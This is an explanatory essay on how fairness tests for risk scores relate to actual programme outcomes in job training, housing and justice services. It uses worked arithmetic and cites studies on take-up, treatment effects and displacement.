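# Fair scores and fair programmes: predictive fairness and programme outcomes in algorithmic resource allocation

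## What a fair score is and what a fair programme is

Algorithmic resource allocation uses statistical predictions to decide who receives a limited service. Job training, tutoring, housing subsidies and schemes that divert people from jail usually have more eligible people than places. Some public agencies now use scores to help fill the places. A score is a number that a model, fitted to past records, calculates for each person, usually the predicted risk of a bad outcome such as long unemployment or a new arrest. The public employment service in Flanders, for example, uses risk scores to help caseworkers decide which jobseekers to contact first (Zezulka and Genin 2024, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*).

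Critics worry that a model trained on old records will carry old discrimination into new decisions. Researchers have responded with tests of predictive fairness, which means that some property of the score, or of the selection an agency makes from it, such as the error rate, is equal across groups. These are usually protected groups, whose members share a characteristic covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex, age or disability. Programme fairness is fairness in how the programme affects people's lives. Judging it means comparing outcomes across groups after people have had the service.

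### From record to outcome

Ana, an invented jobseeker, registers at an employment office with 1,000 people on its books and 200 places on a training course. The office first gathers her records of past jobs, education and earlier spells out of work. Some people's records are worse than others'. A woman's history can be split in two if one database has her maiden name and another her married name, and matching is also less reliable for surnames with several parts, as Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani point out in the textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness*.

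A model then gives Ana a score, say 0.62, based on how often earlier jobseekers with similar records were unemployed six months later. The office sorts everyone by score and works down the list until it reaches capacity, the number of people the programme can serve. The score of the last person to get in is the cut-off. It depends on the budget as well as on the people being scored. With 100 places instead of 200, Ana might miss out with the same score.

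The list now goes to staff. A caseworker may follow or overrule it. If the caseworker follows it, Ana is offered the course, which she may turn down. Take-up is the share of people offered the service who receive it. Since take-up is rarely complete, evaluators often measure the effect of the offer, whether or not people accept, and call this the intent-to-treat effect. The same term covers the effect of giving staff a score, whether or not they use it. If Ana accepts, she attends the course, and six months after registering she either has a job or does not.

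Other programmes follow the same steps with local variations. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which handles misdemeanour cases. A model ranked people with earlier cases by their risk of returning within six months, and staff were to prepare social service plans in advance for the 150 ranked highest. A plan would be used only if the person returned with a new case.

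### Counting correct and wrong selections

In this field, a person has the need if she would have the bad outcome without the programme. Suppose for now that the employment office could find out who has it. Its 1,000 jobseekers fall into two groups of 500, and 200 people in group A have the need, compared with 100 in group B. The invented figures below are broken down by need and by selection.

| | Group A | Group B |
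|---|---|---|
| Selected, has the need (true positive) | 100 | 50 |
| Selected, does not have the need (false positive) | 25 | 25 |
| Not selected, has the need (false negative) | 100 | 50 |
| Not selected, does not have the need (true negative) | 275 | 375 |

Recall is the share of people with the need who are selected. It is 50% in both groups (100 of 200 in group A and 50 of 100 in group B). Precision is the share of selected people who have the need. It is 80% in group A (100 of 125) and 67% in group B (50 of 75).

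Equal opportunity means equal recall in every group, and this selection satisfies it. The selection fails statistical parity, which requires the same selection rate, or the same distribution of scores, in every group, because 25% of group A get a place and 15% of group B do. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the bad outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. For example, if 62% of the people in group A who score 0.62 stay unemployed, 62% of the people in group B with that score should too. The table does not show calibration because it is a property of the score before anyone sets a cut-off.

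When need differs between groups, these properties cannot in general all hold. The share of a group that gets a place equals the share with the need, times recall, divided by precision (for group A, 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25), so if recall and precision are equal across groups, selection rates must differ. Calibration also conflicts with statistical parity, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, because two groups with the same spread of scores and the same rate of bad outcomes at each score must have the same rate of need.

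The best-known dispute in the field is an example of this. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in some US courts. Rodolfa and colleagues recount that false positive rates (the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the bad outcome) were nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and false negative rates were roughly twice as high for white defendants, although precision was similar. Northpointe, which made the score, defended it by pointing to the similar precision. Both sides could be right about their numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when groups have different rates of the outcome but equal precision, an imperfect classifier cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

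### Whom a mistake harms

An agency that cannot satisfy every fairness property has to choose among them, and it usually starts by asking whom a mistake harms. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani separate punitive programmes from assistive ones. Denying bail is punitive, and the harm falls on the person wrongly flagged, so the tests that matter concern false positives. A food subsidy is assistive, and the harm falls on the person who needs help and does not get it.

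The Los Angeles team classed its programme as assistive, because preparing a plan for someone who never came back took staff some effort but did that person no harm. Like most small programmes, it could reach only a small fraction of the people with the need. The false negative rate was therefore close to 100% for every group whatever the model did, and comparing those rates was not very informative. The team compared recall instead, reasoning that if the programme could not serve everyone with the need, the people it did serve should at least reflect how need is distributed across groups.

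The two labels do not settle every case. In *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), the harm of unneeded support depends on how welcome and how restrictive it is. A wrong selection can also hurt someone else. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of the early-warning systems that universities use to find struggling students, notes that a student flagged by mistake risks stigma and takes an advising slot that another student needed.

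We also cannot tell from the score what kind of programme uses it. Zezulka and Genin give the example of two employment policies built on the same risk prediction. One sends the jobseekers at highest risk to training, and the other withholds training from them as hopeless cases, to save money. An inflated risk score would get Ana a training place under the first policy and lose her the place under the second.

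### What the service changes

Recall and precision describe who gets a place but not how the course affects them. Ana has two possible outcomes, one if she takes the course and one if she does not, and the treatment effect is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, so if she takes the course and finds a job, the office cannot tell whether she would have found it anyway.

This gets in the way of auditing as well. Recall counts people who would have stayed unemployed without help, and once help has reached some of them the count is no longer possible, as Rodolfa and colleagues point out with job training as their example. (Their own programme escaped the problem, since staff would act on a plan only after a new case had shown that the person did return.)

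Evaluators can estimate the benefit of a decision only as an average over many people. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) defines this benefit as the expected outcome with the decision minus the expected outcome without it, for people with the same recorded characteristics. These averages can differ by group. A difference between groups in the treatment effect is called differential impact, which is distinct from the legal term "disparate impact".

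In the invented employment office, 40% of group A and 20% of group B would be unemployed at six months without the course. The outcome gap, the difference between groups in the rate of the outcome the programme exists to change, is therefore 20 percentage points. Suppose everyone selected accepts, and in both groups the course finds work for half of the selected people who would otherwise be unemployed. Unemployment falls to 30% in group A and 15% in group B. The gap narrows to 15 points, but group A's rate is still double group B's.

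If the course instead works for half of those with the need in group B but only one in ten in group A, unemployment ends at 38% in group A and 15% in group B. The gap of 23 points is wider than if the office had never run the course. The score and the list of names are identical in the two scenarios, recall is 50% in each group, and both would pass an audit for equal opportunity. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani give a medical example in which a model could identify the people at highest risk of diabetes without bias, but the preventive treatment could still widen the disparity in diabetes if it worked much better for people with a certain genetic background.

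### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers were studying how scores affect outcomes before the Los Angeles study. Zezulka and Genin report that in 2018 Liu and colleagues used a two-stage model to show that fairness constraints on predictions can, under some conditions, worsen outcomes for disadvantaged groups. A year later the legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Rodolfa and colleagues cite, suggested judging algorithms by their actual long-term impact on disparities. Most of the Los Angeles study concerns choosing a fairness metric and adjusting the selection to meet it. In the closing discussion, Rodolfa and colleagues wrote that fair decisions made with a predictive model are an element of fairness in outcomes but "far from sufficient to ensure it". They asked programmes to assess whether their effects might differ across protected groups, and to use what they learn both in choosing people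 and in designing the service.

They had no outcome data to support this. The City Attorney's Office was still putting the system into use, and they assumed that the plans would help people at all, an assumption they said needs regular testing. Their reasoning about recall follows the same logic as the invented figures. If the service works equally well for everyone, equal recall improves outcomes in proportion and leaves existing disparities between groups in place, so they also gave the office an option that set recall higher for groups with higher rates of return.

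Philosophers and social scientists have made a similar distinction. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that the search for a single formal test of algorithmic fairness is misconceived, because a decision system first predicts something about a person and then allocates a good. The predictions can be biased, with errors falling systematically on one group, and the allocations can violate whatever principle of distributive justice suits the good. Beigang holds that a permissible system needs both kinds of fairness.

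Much of the argument rests on two invented cases of eight people each. In one, a system recommends closer monitoring of former offenders whose predicted risk exceeds 0.7, and it bases its predictions only on their neighbourhood. Two of the four white people and two of the four non-white people reoffend, yet the average predicted risk is 0.35 for the white people and 0.65 for the non-white people. Assuming that monitoring should go to those who will reoffend, the rule is sound but the predictions need correcting.

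The other case is a university that admits applicants with good predicted results. The prediction errors fall equally on applicants with and without dyslexia, but the university admits two of the four without it and only one of the four with it. If dyslexia should not affect admission, better predictions would not solve the problem, and the university would have to change the rule, perhaps by setting a different cut-off. Beigang accepts statistical parity only as a test of allocations because it takes no account of whether a prediction is true.

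One objection is that the line between predicting and deciding is blurry, since some philosophers use decision theory to analyse how beliefs are formed. Beigang replies that in these systems the difference between estimating a property and allocating a good is clear enough. The reply seems right for ranked lists with a cut-off, where changing the budget changes the decisions but not the predictions.

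Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, draw nearly the same distinction in different terms. For them, the algorithm that makes the predictions can be fair or unfair, while the rule for sharing out the good can be just or unjust. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may be following a just principle, that of desert, but its decisions are still unfair if its model underestimates women's chances of repaying.

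They disagree with most of the field about protected groups. They think prediction errors should not depend on any characteristic, protected or not, because an employment agency often has a monopoly on what it allocates. If its model's predictions are wrong for left-handed people, for instance, those people have nowhere else to go. They concede that nobody can fully verify that a model meets this standard, since no one observes every characteristic. They think corrections for past discrimination belong in the allocation rule.

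Kuppler and colleagues give outcomes a larger role than Beigang, who judges an allocation by who receives the good and not by what it does for them. Two of the principles they discuss, equal outcomes and efficiency, require an estimate of the good's effect on each candidate. They imagine two units of a good and three candidates, whose outcomes would rise by two, three and four points if they received a unit. Efficiency gives the units to the candidates who would gain three and four. Equal outcomes gives them to those who would gain two and four, because the candidate who would gain three is already about as well off as the others would be after being helped. Kuppler and colleagues do not say which principle an agency should adopt; they expect the choice to emerge from bargaining among the agency, politicians, candidates and the public.

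Zezulka and Genin build on both papers. They argue that it is policies and their effects that are just or unjust, and that the comparison should be between inequality before and after a scoring system goes into use. They also argue that an agency should forecast how fairness constraints on predictions will affect outcomes before it imposes them, though they do not claim that such constraints always make matters worse.

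## How results become unequal after an equal score

In the invented employment office, the same list of names narrowed the gap between two groups when the course worked equally well for both, and widened it when the course worked badly for group A. Groups can also differ in how often caseworkers pass over people on the list, how often people turn the offer down, and how often those who find work take jobs that others would have had. Simple arithmetic connects most of these steps to the outcome gap.

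### The arithmetic

For each group:

rate of the bad outcome after the programme = need × (1 − recall × take-up × share prevented)

Need here is the share of the group that would have the bad outcome without help. Take-up is the share of selected people in need who take part. The share prevented is the proportion of participants in need who avoid the bad outcome because of the programme. The formula holds if the programme has no effect on participants who are not in need or on anyone outside it.

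In a larger example, an office has 1,000 jobseekers in each group. Without a course, 40% of group A and 20% of group B would still be out of work after six months. The office has 180 places and fills them using a score with a precision of two thirds and a recall of 20% in both groups, so the score would pass an audit on either measure. Take-up is 50% in group A and 75% in group B. Among participants who would otherwise still be out of work, the course helps 20% in group A and 40% in group B find a job.

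| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the need | 400 | 200 |
| Get an offer | 120 | 60 |
| Get an offer and have the need | 80 | 40 |
| Have the need and take part | 40 | 30 |
| Find work because of the course | 8 | 12 |
| Out of work after six months | 392 | 188 |

Group A got twice as many offers, but the gap grew from 20 points to 20.4 (39.2% against 18.8%).

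If both groups had group B's take-up and prevention rates, 24 people in group A and 12 in group B would find work through the course, and unemployment would end at 37.6% and 18.8%. The gap would narrow to 18.8 points, but group A's rate would still be exactly double group B's. When recall, take-up and prevention are all equal, the formula multiplies both groups' need by the same number (here 0.94), so the ratio between them stays the same. Rodolfa and colleagues' point about equal recall rests on this arithmetic.

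With equal recall, the gap in points narrows only if the course prevents more cases in group A than in group B. Group A has twice as many people in need, so this happens when its take-up multiplied by its prevention rate is more than half of group B's. In the first version, the product was a third of group B's (0.10 against 0.30).

### Scarcity and strict ranking

Capacity limits how much any of this can achieve. With recall of 20%, a course that everyone accepted and that always worked would still leave 32% of group A and 16% of group B out of work. Real programmes often reach far fewer people. In the Los Angeles data, 18,374 of 415,614 people had a new case or jail booking within six months, and the 150 people at the top of the list included 109 of them, a recall of 0.6%. Preventing all 109 returns would have lowered the overall rate from 4.42% to 4.39%. (The office's plans start only after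 a return, so they aim at later ones.)

Scarcity also changes how places are divided between groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of allocating places among categories of people. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places. The paper assumes that everyone in a category has the same chance of a place, regardless of group, so any gap between groups must come from the allocation rule and how the groups are spread across the categories.

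They measured the gap in percentage points and as a ratio, which behave differently when places are few. The gap in points stays small because both groups' chances are small, but the ratio has no upper limit. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get a place, the gap is 39 points and the ratio is 40. If a slightly bigger budget then adds one percentage point to each group, the gap is still 39 points but the ratio falls to about 20.

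Moon and Guha apply a hypothetical rule to shelter counts from a large North American city in October 2024. The rule puts families ahead of single adults for permanent housing and does not mention refugee claimants. With housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get a home, compared with 4.4% of other people, a 26% better chance. Giving families 70% of the homes and single adults 30% would cut this relative gap to 13%, though Moon and Guha chose those weights arbitrarily.

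Such a ratio becomes extreme when one group has almost nobody near the top of the ranking. In the shelter example, the ratio stops rising once every home goes to a family, because both groups include families.

In a follow-up paper, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, replaced the categories with a continuous score. In their model, risk follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread but averages that lie a distance Δ apart. The score tracks true risk with a fidelity ρ between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (perfect), and the agency selects everyone above a cut-off t. Far out in the tail, the share of a group above the cut-off shrinks roughly in line with exp(−(t − ρμ)²/2), where μ is the group's average risk. Dividing one group's share by the other's cancels the t² terms, and what still depends on the cut-off is

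relative gap ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Scarcity raises t, a better model raises ρ, and the two are multiplied together. If the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart and the score is perfect, raising the cut-off by one standard deviation multiplies the ratio by about 1.65. With a fidelity of 0.4, the same change multiplies it by 1.22.

Moon and colleagues then simulated selections from two real datasets. In one, a language model read 37,201 case notes on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency, and a family's risk was the share of its notes that recorded no progress towards the family's goals. In the other, a model predicted the risk of dying from breast cancer within five years for patients in a US registry, without using race. The table gives the share of each group that a strict ranking would select.

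| Share selected overall | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60.6% | 52.4% | 1.2 | 67.3% | 53.3% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.5 | 37.3% | 23.3% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 8.8% | 4.5% | 2.0 |

Moon and colleagues treat a growing ratio as growing inequality, arguing that people who are nearly shut out experience it that way. But in both datasets the group with the higher average risk gains, as one would want from a service that helps. In the cancer data, 10.7% of Black patients and 5.5% of white patients died of the disease within five years. Selecting Black patients twice as often is therefore about what equal opportunity requires, provided precision is the same in both groups. Moon and colleagues accept that whether a wide ratio is harmful depends on if the thing being allocated is a benefit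 or a burden.

The result still matters for an agency that has tested its score, because the test applies to one cut-off. If the budget falls from 180 places to 60, the cut-off moves to a different part of the score distribution, and recall may no longer be equal between groups.

### What staff do with the list

The formula uses recall after staff have made their decisions, because people benefit from an offer, not from being on the list. Suppose caseworkers in the invented office pass over 20 of the 80 people in group A who are on the list and have the need. Recall in group A drops from 20% to 15%, while an audit of the score still finds 20%. Staff can override the score in many places, as child protection screeners can in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

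Discretion could also narrow gaps. When Moon and colleagues added random noise to the Toronto and cancer scores, the ratio between the groups rose much less as places became scarce. They conclude that imprecise human judgement has unintentionally limited disparities, because it leaves people in the lower-ranked group some chance of selection. They do not dispute the evidence of racial bias in caseworkers' decisions.

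Findings about random noise may not apply to caseworkers' decisions, because the simulated noise was unrelated to group membership and a caseworker's reasons for skipping someone may well be related to it. Noise also evens out selection partly by moving places from people at higher risk to people at lower risk. When Moon and colleagues made the score noisier for the lower-risk group only, the relative gap widened. They expect this case to be more realistic, since agencies often have less information on marginalised people.

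### Unequal take-up

Many services that use scores are voluntary. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the Hello Baby programme in Allegheny County, in which a model ranks families for support they are free to refuse. In other programmes, people want the service but cannot use what they are offered.

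The main US housing subsidy, the housing choice voucher, is an example. Agencies mostly hand out vouchers from waiting lists rather than by risk score, but the step after the offer is the same. The recipient has to find a landlord who will take the voucher and a home that passes a federal inspection, often within 60 days. Ellen, O'Regan and Strochak (2024), in *Housing Voucher Lease-Up Rates*, followed about 85,000 new recipients a year at 433 metropolitan housing agencies from 2015 to 2019. Only 61% had leased a home within six months. The average wait for a voucher was two and a half years, according to *New Study on HCV Lease-Up Rates Finds Variation Across Race and Location*, a summary of the research by CLPHA, an association of large housing authorities, so many of the others had waited a long time without getting a home through the programme.

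Ellen and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic voucher recipients were less likely than others in the same area to lease a home within 60 days, even after controlling for market conditions. They suggest that older and neglected housing in historically Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods, discrimination by landlords, and smaller savings may have contributed, though their data cannot establish causes. The gap was smaller at 180 days, so an agency that withdraws unused vouchers after 60 days makes the larger gap permanent, even if it offered vouchers to every group in proportion to need.

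Some programmes have similar take-up across groups. Khadduri, Walton and Solari (2021), in *How Well Do Housing Vouchers Work for Black Families Experiencing Homelessness?*, looked at families who had priority access to vouchers and moved out of emergency shelters. Black and white families used the vouchers at similarly high rates and left the programme at similar rates. So an agency cannot assume that a gap in one programme will appear in another, even when both provide the same voucher.

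Take-up also varies with need. From 2007 to 2010, France ran a randomised trial of intensive job counselling for young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated caseworker and weekly meetings. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) report in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* that only 35% of those offered counselling enrolled. Take-up was 43% among people without a job at the start and 25% among those with one. Of those who did not take part, 46% said they had started a job or were about to, and about 17% thought the counselling useless or too time-consuming.

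A low overall acceptance rate can overstate the problem if many of the refusals come from people who no longer need help. The overall rate can also hide a gap between groups. In the two-group example, if people with and without the need accept equally often, 105 of the 180 people with an offer accept. That rate of 58% looks unremarkable, but group A's rate is 50% and group B's is 75%.

### A service that suits one group better

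The French trial also shows how the last term in the formula, the share prevented, can differ between groups. After eight months, jobseekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who were not. Men accounted for most of that effect, although nearly two thirds of the sample were women, according to *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes.

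The trial had the same entry rules for both sexes and assigned offers by lottery, so it would have passed any audit of selection.

Crépon and colleagues had not expected the difference between men and women and could not explain it. When they split the sample by education, men and women with less higher education had the same pattern of results. Among those with more, the programme had a large effect on men and none on women. Marital status made no difference. Reweighting the men to match the occupations women were looking for changed only some of the men's results, and reweighting the women to match the men's occupations changed little.

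Earlier research on similar programmes found, if anything, larger effects for women. Crépon and colleagues cite a survey of the literature from 1999 to 2006 in which half the papers found larger effects for women and half found little difference. A surprising result in a subgroup may be due to chance, so the trial is weak evidence that counselling generally works better for men. It is better evidence that an agency cannot infer the effect on each group from the average effect or from results in another country.

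It would also be wrong to conclude that the counselling widened the gap between men and women. The men without an offer lost ground.

### Gains at other people's expense

If a counselled jobseeker gets a job that another applicant would have got, the programme has changed who is unemployed but not how many people are. Economists call this displacement. An ordinary trial compares people with and without an offer in the same town, so it misses displacement and counts the other applicants' losses as part of the programme's benefit.

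Crépon and colleagues drew lots twice so that the French trial could detect displacement. They first assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible jobseekers who would get an offer (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then drew the individuals within each area. This let them compare jobseekers who got no offer in areas where others did against jobseekers in areas where nobody did.

Among those not in work at the start, jobseekers who were passed over in programme areas were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job after eight months than jobseekers in areas without the programme, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. It nearly cancels the 2.5-point advantage of the people with an offer. Low take-up is part of the reason, because those who got an offer and did not enrol faced the same extra competition as everyone else.

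Crépon and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 people who took part, 36 had a long-term job because of the programme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 people in the same areas who did not take part had lost out on one. That is a net loss of 12 jobs. The margin of error on the net figure includes zero, so the result does not establish that the programme destroyed jobs, but Crépon and colleagues could not rule out that it created none. A standard comparison within each area would have given an estimate of 57 jobs created by the counselling. The gains had disappeared by twelve months.

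Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In areas with high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, jobseekers who were not offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas without it. Displacement was also stronger in occupations where graduates competed mainly with one another. It was clear among men but not among women, so the men's gains are weak evidence about the gap between the sexes.

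In the trial, the effect on people without an offer did not clearly grow with the share of jobseekers who had one, although it should have if the programme displaced other jobseekers. Crépon and colleagues attribute this to a lack of statistical power. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so even raising the share of them with an offer from 25% to 75% meant extra offers for less than 10% of young jobseekers. The other studies they review have mixed results. An evaluation of the UK's New Deal for the young unemployed found no significant effect on people outside the programme, while a Danish study of job search assistance found signs of substantial losses.

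Displacement matters most when people compete for a fixed number of things, such as jobs in a recession or flats in a tight rental market. It matters much less for, say, tutoring towards an exam that everyone can pass. Displacement adds a term that the formula leaves out, and the people who lose out may come mainly from one group. Suppose that, in the two-group example, 10 of the 20 jobs found through the course would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers on the office's books, seven of them in group A. Unemployment then ends at 39.9% in group A and 19.1% in group B, a gap of 20.8 points. Crépon and colleagues had no data on jobseekers who were not eligible for the counselling, such as those without a degree, so they could not tell how much of the displacement affected those jobseekers.

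## Choosing the gap the programme should close

An agency can predict how wide a gap will be from need, recall, take-up and prevention, but these quantities don't determine which gap it should try to close. It has to decide that before it measures anything, by choosing an outcome, the groups to compare and what should be equal between them.

The choice of outcome can determine whether there seems to be a gap. In 2022, Los Angeles County had more than 69,000 homeless people and about 30,000 permanent housing units. Agencies there pool their housing and match people to it using a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in 2018 a committee of the homeless services authority reported that Black people seemed to get matched to housing at the same rate as white people, but returned to homelessness more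 often than any other racial or ethnic group.

The choice of groups matters too, because comparing all women with all men would hide large differences among women. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) estimated which of three services would suit each of 3,375 homeless households best. They estimated that the most intensive service was best for 70% of single women without children, but for only 15% of single mothers.

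The agency must also decide what to equalise. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs phone-based health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of weekly calls to keep them engaged. As Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) describe in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, it wants engagement to be equal across demographic groups after the calls, rather than to share the calls out in proportion to each group's size.

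### Five goals for one course

In the invented employment office with 1,000 jobseekers in each group, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B would still be out of work after six months. Of the 180 people who get an offer, 120 have this need. An offer to someone in need leads to a job 10% of the time in group A and 30% in group B (the take-up rate multiplied by the share of participants whose unemployment is prevented). Suppose the office can divide those 120 offers between the groups in any way.

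For each group, improvement = need × recall × take-up × share prevented. The final rate is need minus improvement.

| Goal | Formula | Offers to people in need (A, B) | Jobs gained (A, B) | Out of work at six months (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access among those in need | recall in A = recall in B | 80, 40 | 8, 12 | 39.2%, 18.8% |
| Equal improvement | improvement in A = improvement in B | 90, 30 | 9, 9 | 39.1%, 19.1% |
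| Equal final outcomes | final rate in A = final rate in B | 120, 0 (the closest possible) | 12, 0 | 38.8%, 20.0% |
| Priority to the worst off | lowest possible value of the higher final rate | 120, 0 | 12, 0 | 38.8%, 20.0% |
| Greatest total benefit | highest possible sum of the improvements | 0, 120 | 0, 36 | 40.0%, 16.4% |

Aiming to help the most people produces three times as many jobs as giving priority to the worst off, but it gives group A nothing. To compare the goals this way, a real office would first have to forecast the effects, as Zezulka and Genin did with Swiss employment data.

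Equal final outcomes and priority to the worst off lead to the same allocation here, but they are different goals. Suppose ten more places open in a town where only members of group B live. Filling them would widen the gap, so an office that cared only about equal outcomes would leave them empty. An office that gave priority to the worst off would have no reason to leave them empty, because filling them would take nothing from group A.

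No division of the 120 offers makes final outcomes equal, and this is a common problem. Boehmer and Kreisel prove that when people start from unequal positions, there may be no way to allocate indivisible goods so that people's final positions pass a standard fairness test. When people start from equal positions, such an allocation always exists.

A difficulty with equal access is that it can give most of the places to the group the agency knows least about. Suppose 100 people in each group of 1,000 have the need. In the first group the score identifies them perfectly, and in the second it is no better than chance. To reach half of those in need in each group, the agency must select 50 people from the first group and 500 from the second, so 91% of the places go to the second group. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that this happens under many natural distributions of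 risk. In extreme cases, nearly all the places go to a group about which the agency has almost no information.

Maximising total benefit can favour one group even when the services help both groups equally on average. Mashiat and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average benefit from each of three services, but benefits varied more from person to person in one group. When they maximised the total, 65% of the more varied group got the service that was best for them, compared with 46% of the other group.

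The goals do not conflict when the group that is behind also gains more from the service, because favouring it then raises the total and narrows the gap. He, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, found this pattern in data on school funding and test scores in US counties, where scores responded more to funding in places with more Black families. They also simulated a policy that keeps the outcome gap below a fixed limit. Total benefit was much higher when the policy could treat the groups at different rates, especially when the limit was tight.

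### What Jo and colleagues proved

Jo and colleagues ask when an agency can have both fair allocation and equal outcomes. They assume that housing makes no one worse off on average, and that the agency can decide who gets housing but cannot improve the housing.

Suppose first that every group gets housing at the same rate, and that within each group the places do not go mainly to those who would gain most. Outcomes are then equal only if

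difference in treatment effect × share of people housed = difference in outcomes without housing

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would return to homelessness without help, and the programme can house 30% of each group. To equalise the return rates, housing would have to reduce returns by 67 percentage points more in group A than in group B. That is impossible, since only 60% of group A would return without housing.

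US federal guidance is to house the most vulnerable people first, so many agencies allocate housing by a risk score. People with the same score then have the same chance of a home, whichever group they belong to. Jo and colleagues show that this usually leaves outcomes unequal between groups, even if the score is perfectly calibrated, because the score predicts what would happen to people without housing, not how much housing would help them.

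An invented city has 1,000 homeless people in each of two groups, A and B, and a score with only two values, high and low. In both groups, 60% of people with the high score and 20% of those with the low score would return to homelessness if they were not housed, so the score is calibrated. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have the high score, so without housing 40% of group A and 30% of group B would return. The city houses everyone with the high score.

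If housing cuts their rate of return by 20 points in both groups, the overall rates fall to 30% and 25%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. If it cuts the rate by 10 points in group A and 40 in group B, the overall rates fall to 35% and 20%, and the gap grows to 15 points.

An agency can sometimes narrow the gap between groups by considering how much each person would benefit (the treatment effect) as well as their risk. Jo and colleagues prove that for any rule based on risk alone, some rule based on both risk and treatment effects leaves a gap that is no wider. Using other personal characteristics can narrow it further, and using group membership directly does at least as well as using all the other characteristics. If the treatment effect in each worse-off group is at least as large as its shortfall, and there is enough housing, allocating by group can make outcomes equal.

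These gains have drawbacks. A rule that follows treatment effects no longer puts the most vulnerable people first, and a rule that uses group membership may be illegal. Assuming that the service is fixed also excludes the obvious remedy of improving it. In the invented city, finding out why housing works so badly for group A might achieve more than any new allocation rule.

### Measuring improvement

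Agencies that agree to equalise improvement still have to decide what to measure it against. Mashiat and colleagues used records from 2007 to 2014 and a model's estimate of each household's chance of staying out of the homeless system for two years under each service. The services were transitional housing (up to two years with intensive support), rapid rehousing (six months in a rented home) and an emergency shelter bed. They defined improvement as how much better a household does than it would have with its worst service, and regret as how much worse it does than it would have with its best.

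For any household, improvement and regret add up to the difference between its best and worst service. If that difference is larger on average in one group, the groups cannot be equal on both measures. It averaged 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for households with children. Under caseworkers' actual assignments, households without children had 1.3 points more improvement, while households with children had 1.6 points less regret. Black men likewise gained more than white men relative to their worst option but were further from their best. These differences are small and come from a model's predictions, not a trial, but which group the system favoured still depended on the measure.

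The comparison between groups also depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. In one simulation by Mashiat and colleagues, three services were worth on average 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to people in one group and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.63 to people in the other. Assigning services at random gave the first group about 0.10 more than its worst service and the second group about 0.11 more, so the second group seemed to do slightly better. But the first group got 1.5 times the value of its worst service, while the second got less than 1.3 times. Mashiat and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that a policy can equalise both measures only if the groups have the same starting points or if nobody gains anything.

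The outcome gap has the same problem. Suppose a course cuts unemployment from 40% to 36% in group A and from 20% to 17% in group B. The absolute gap narrows from 20 points to 19, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.12. Group A had the larger fall in points (4 against 3), and group B had the larger proportional fall (15% against 10%). If group A's rate starts at twice group B's, the absolute gap narrows and the ratio rises whenever group A's proportional fall is smaller than group B's but more than half as large.

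The ratio also depends on whether the agency counts failures or successes. Employment in this example rises from 60% to 64% in group A and from 80% to 83% in group B, so the ratio of employment rates rises from 0.75 to 0.77, closer to equality. An agency could truthfully announce that the relative gap had widened or that it had narrowed. Fixing the measure before launch and publishing each group's rates would make it harder to choose the more flattering version afterwards.

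### The dispute over group criteria

Supporters of group criteria such as equal recall see them as a safeguard against discrimination, and the criteria have led to some repairs. Narayanan (2026) is mostly critical of them in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* but lists several such cases. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that had a gender bias, and a UK police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

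Equal access also protects people from an agency's failings. In the five-goal example, maximising total benefit takes every place away from group A because the office chose a course that suits the group badly. An equal-recall rule would prevent that, and the office could check compliance without estimating treatment effects, but the rule would not make the course suit group A any better.

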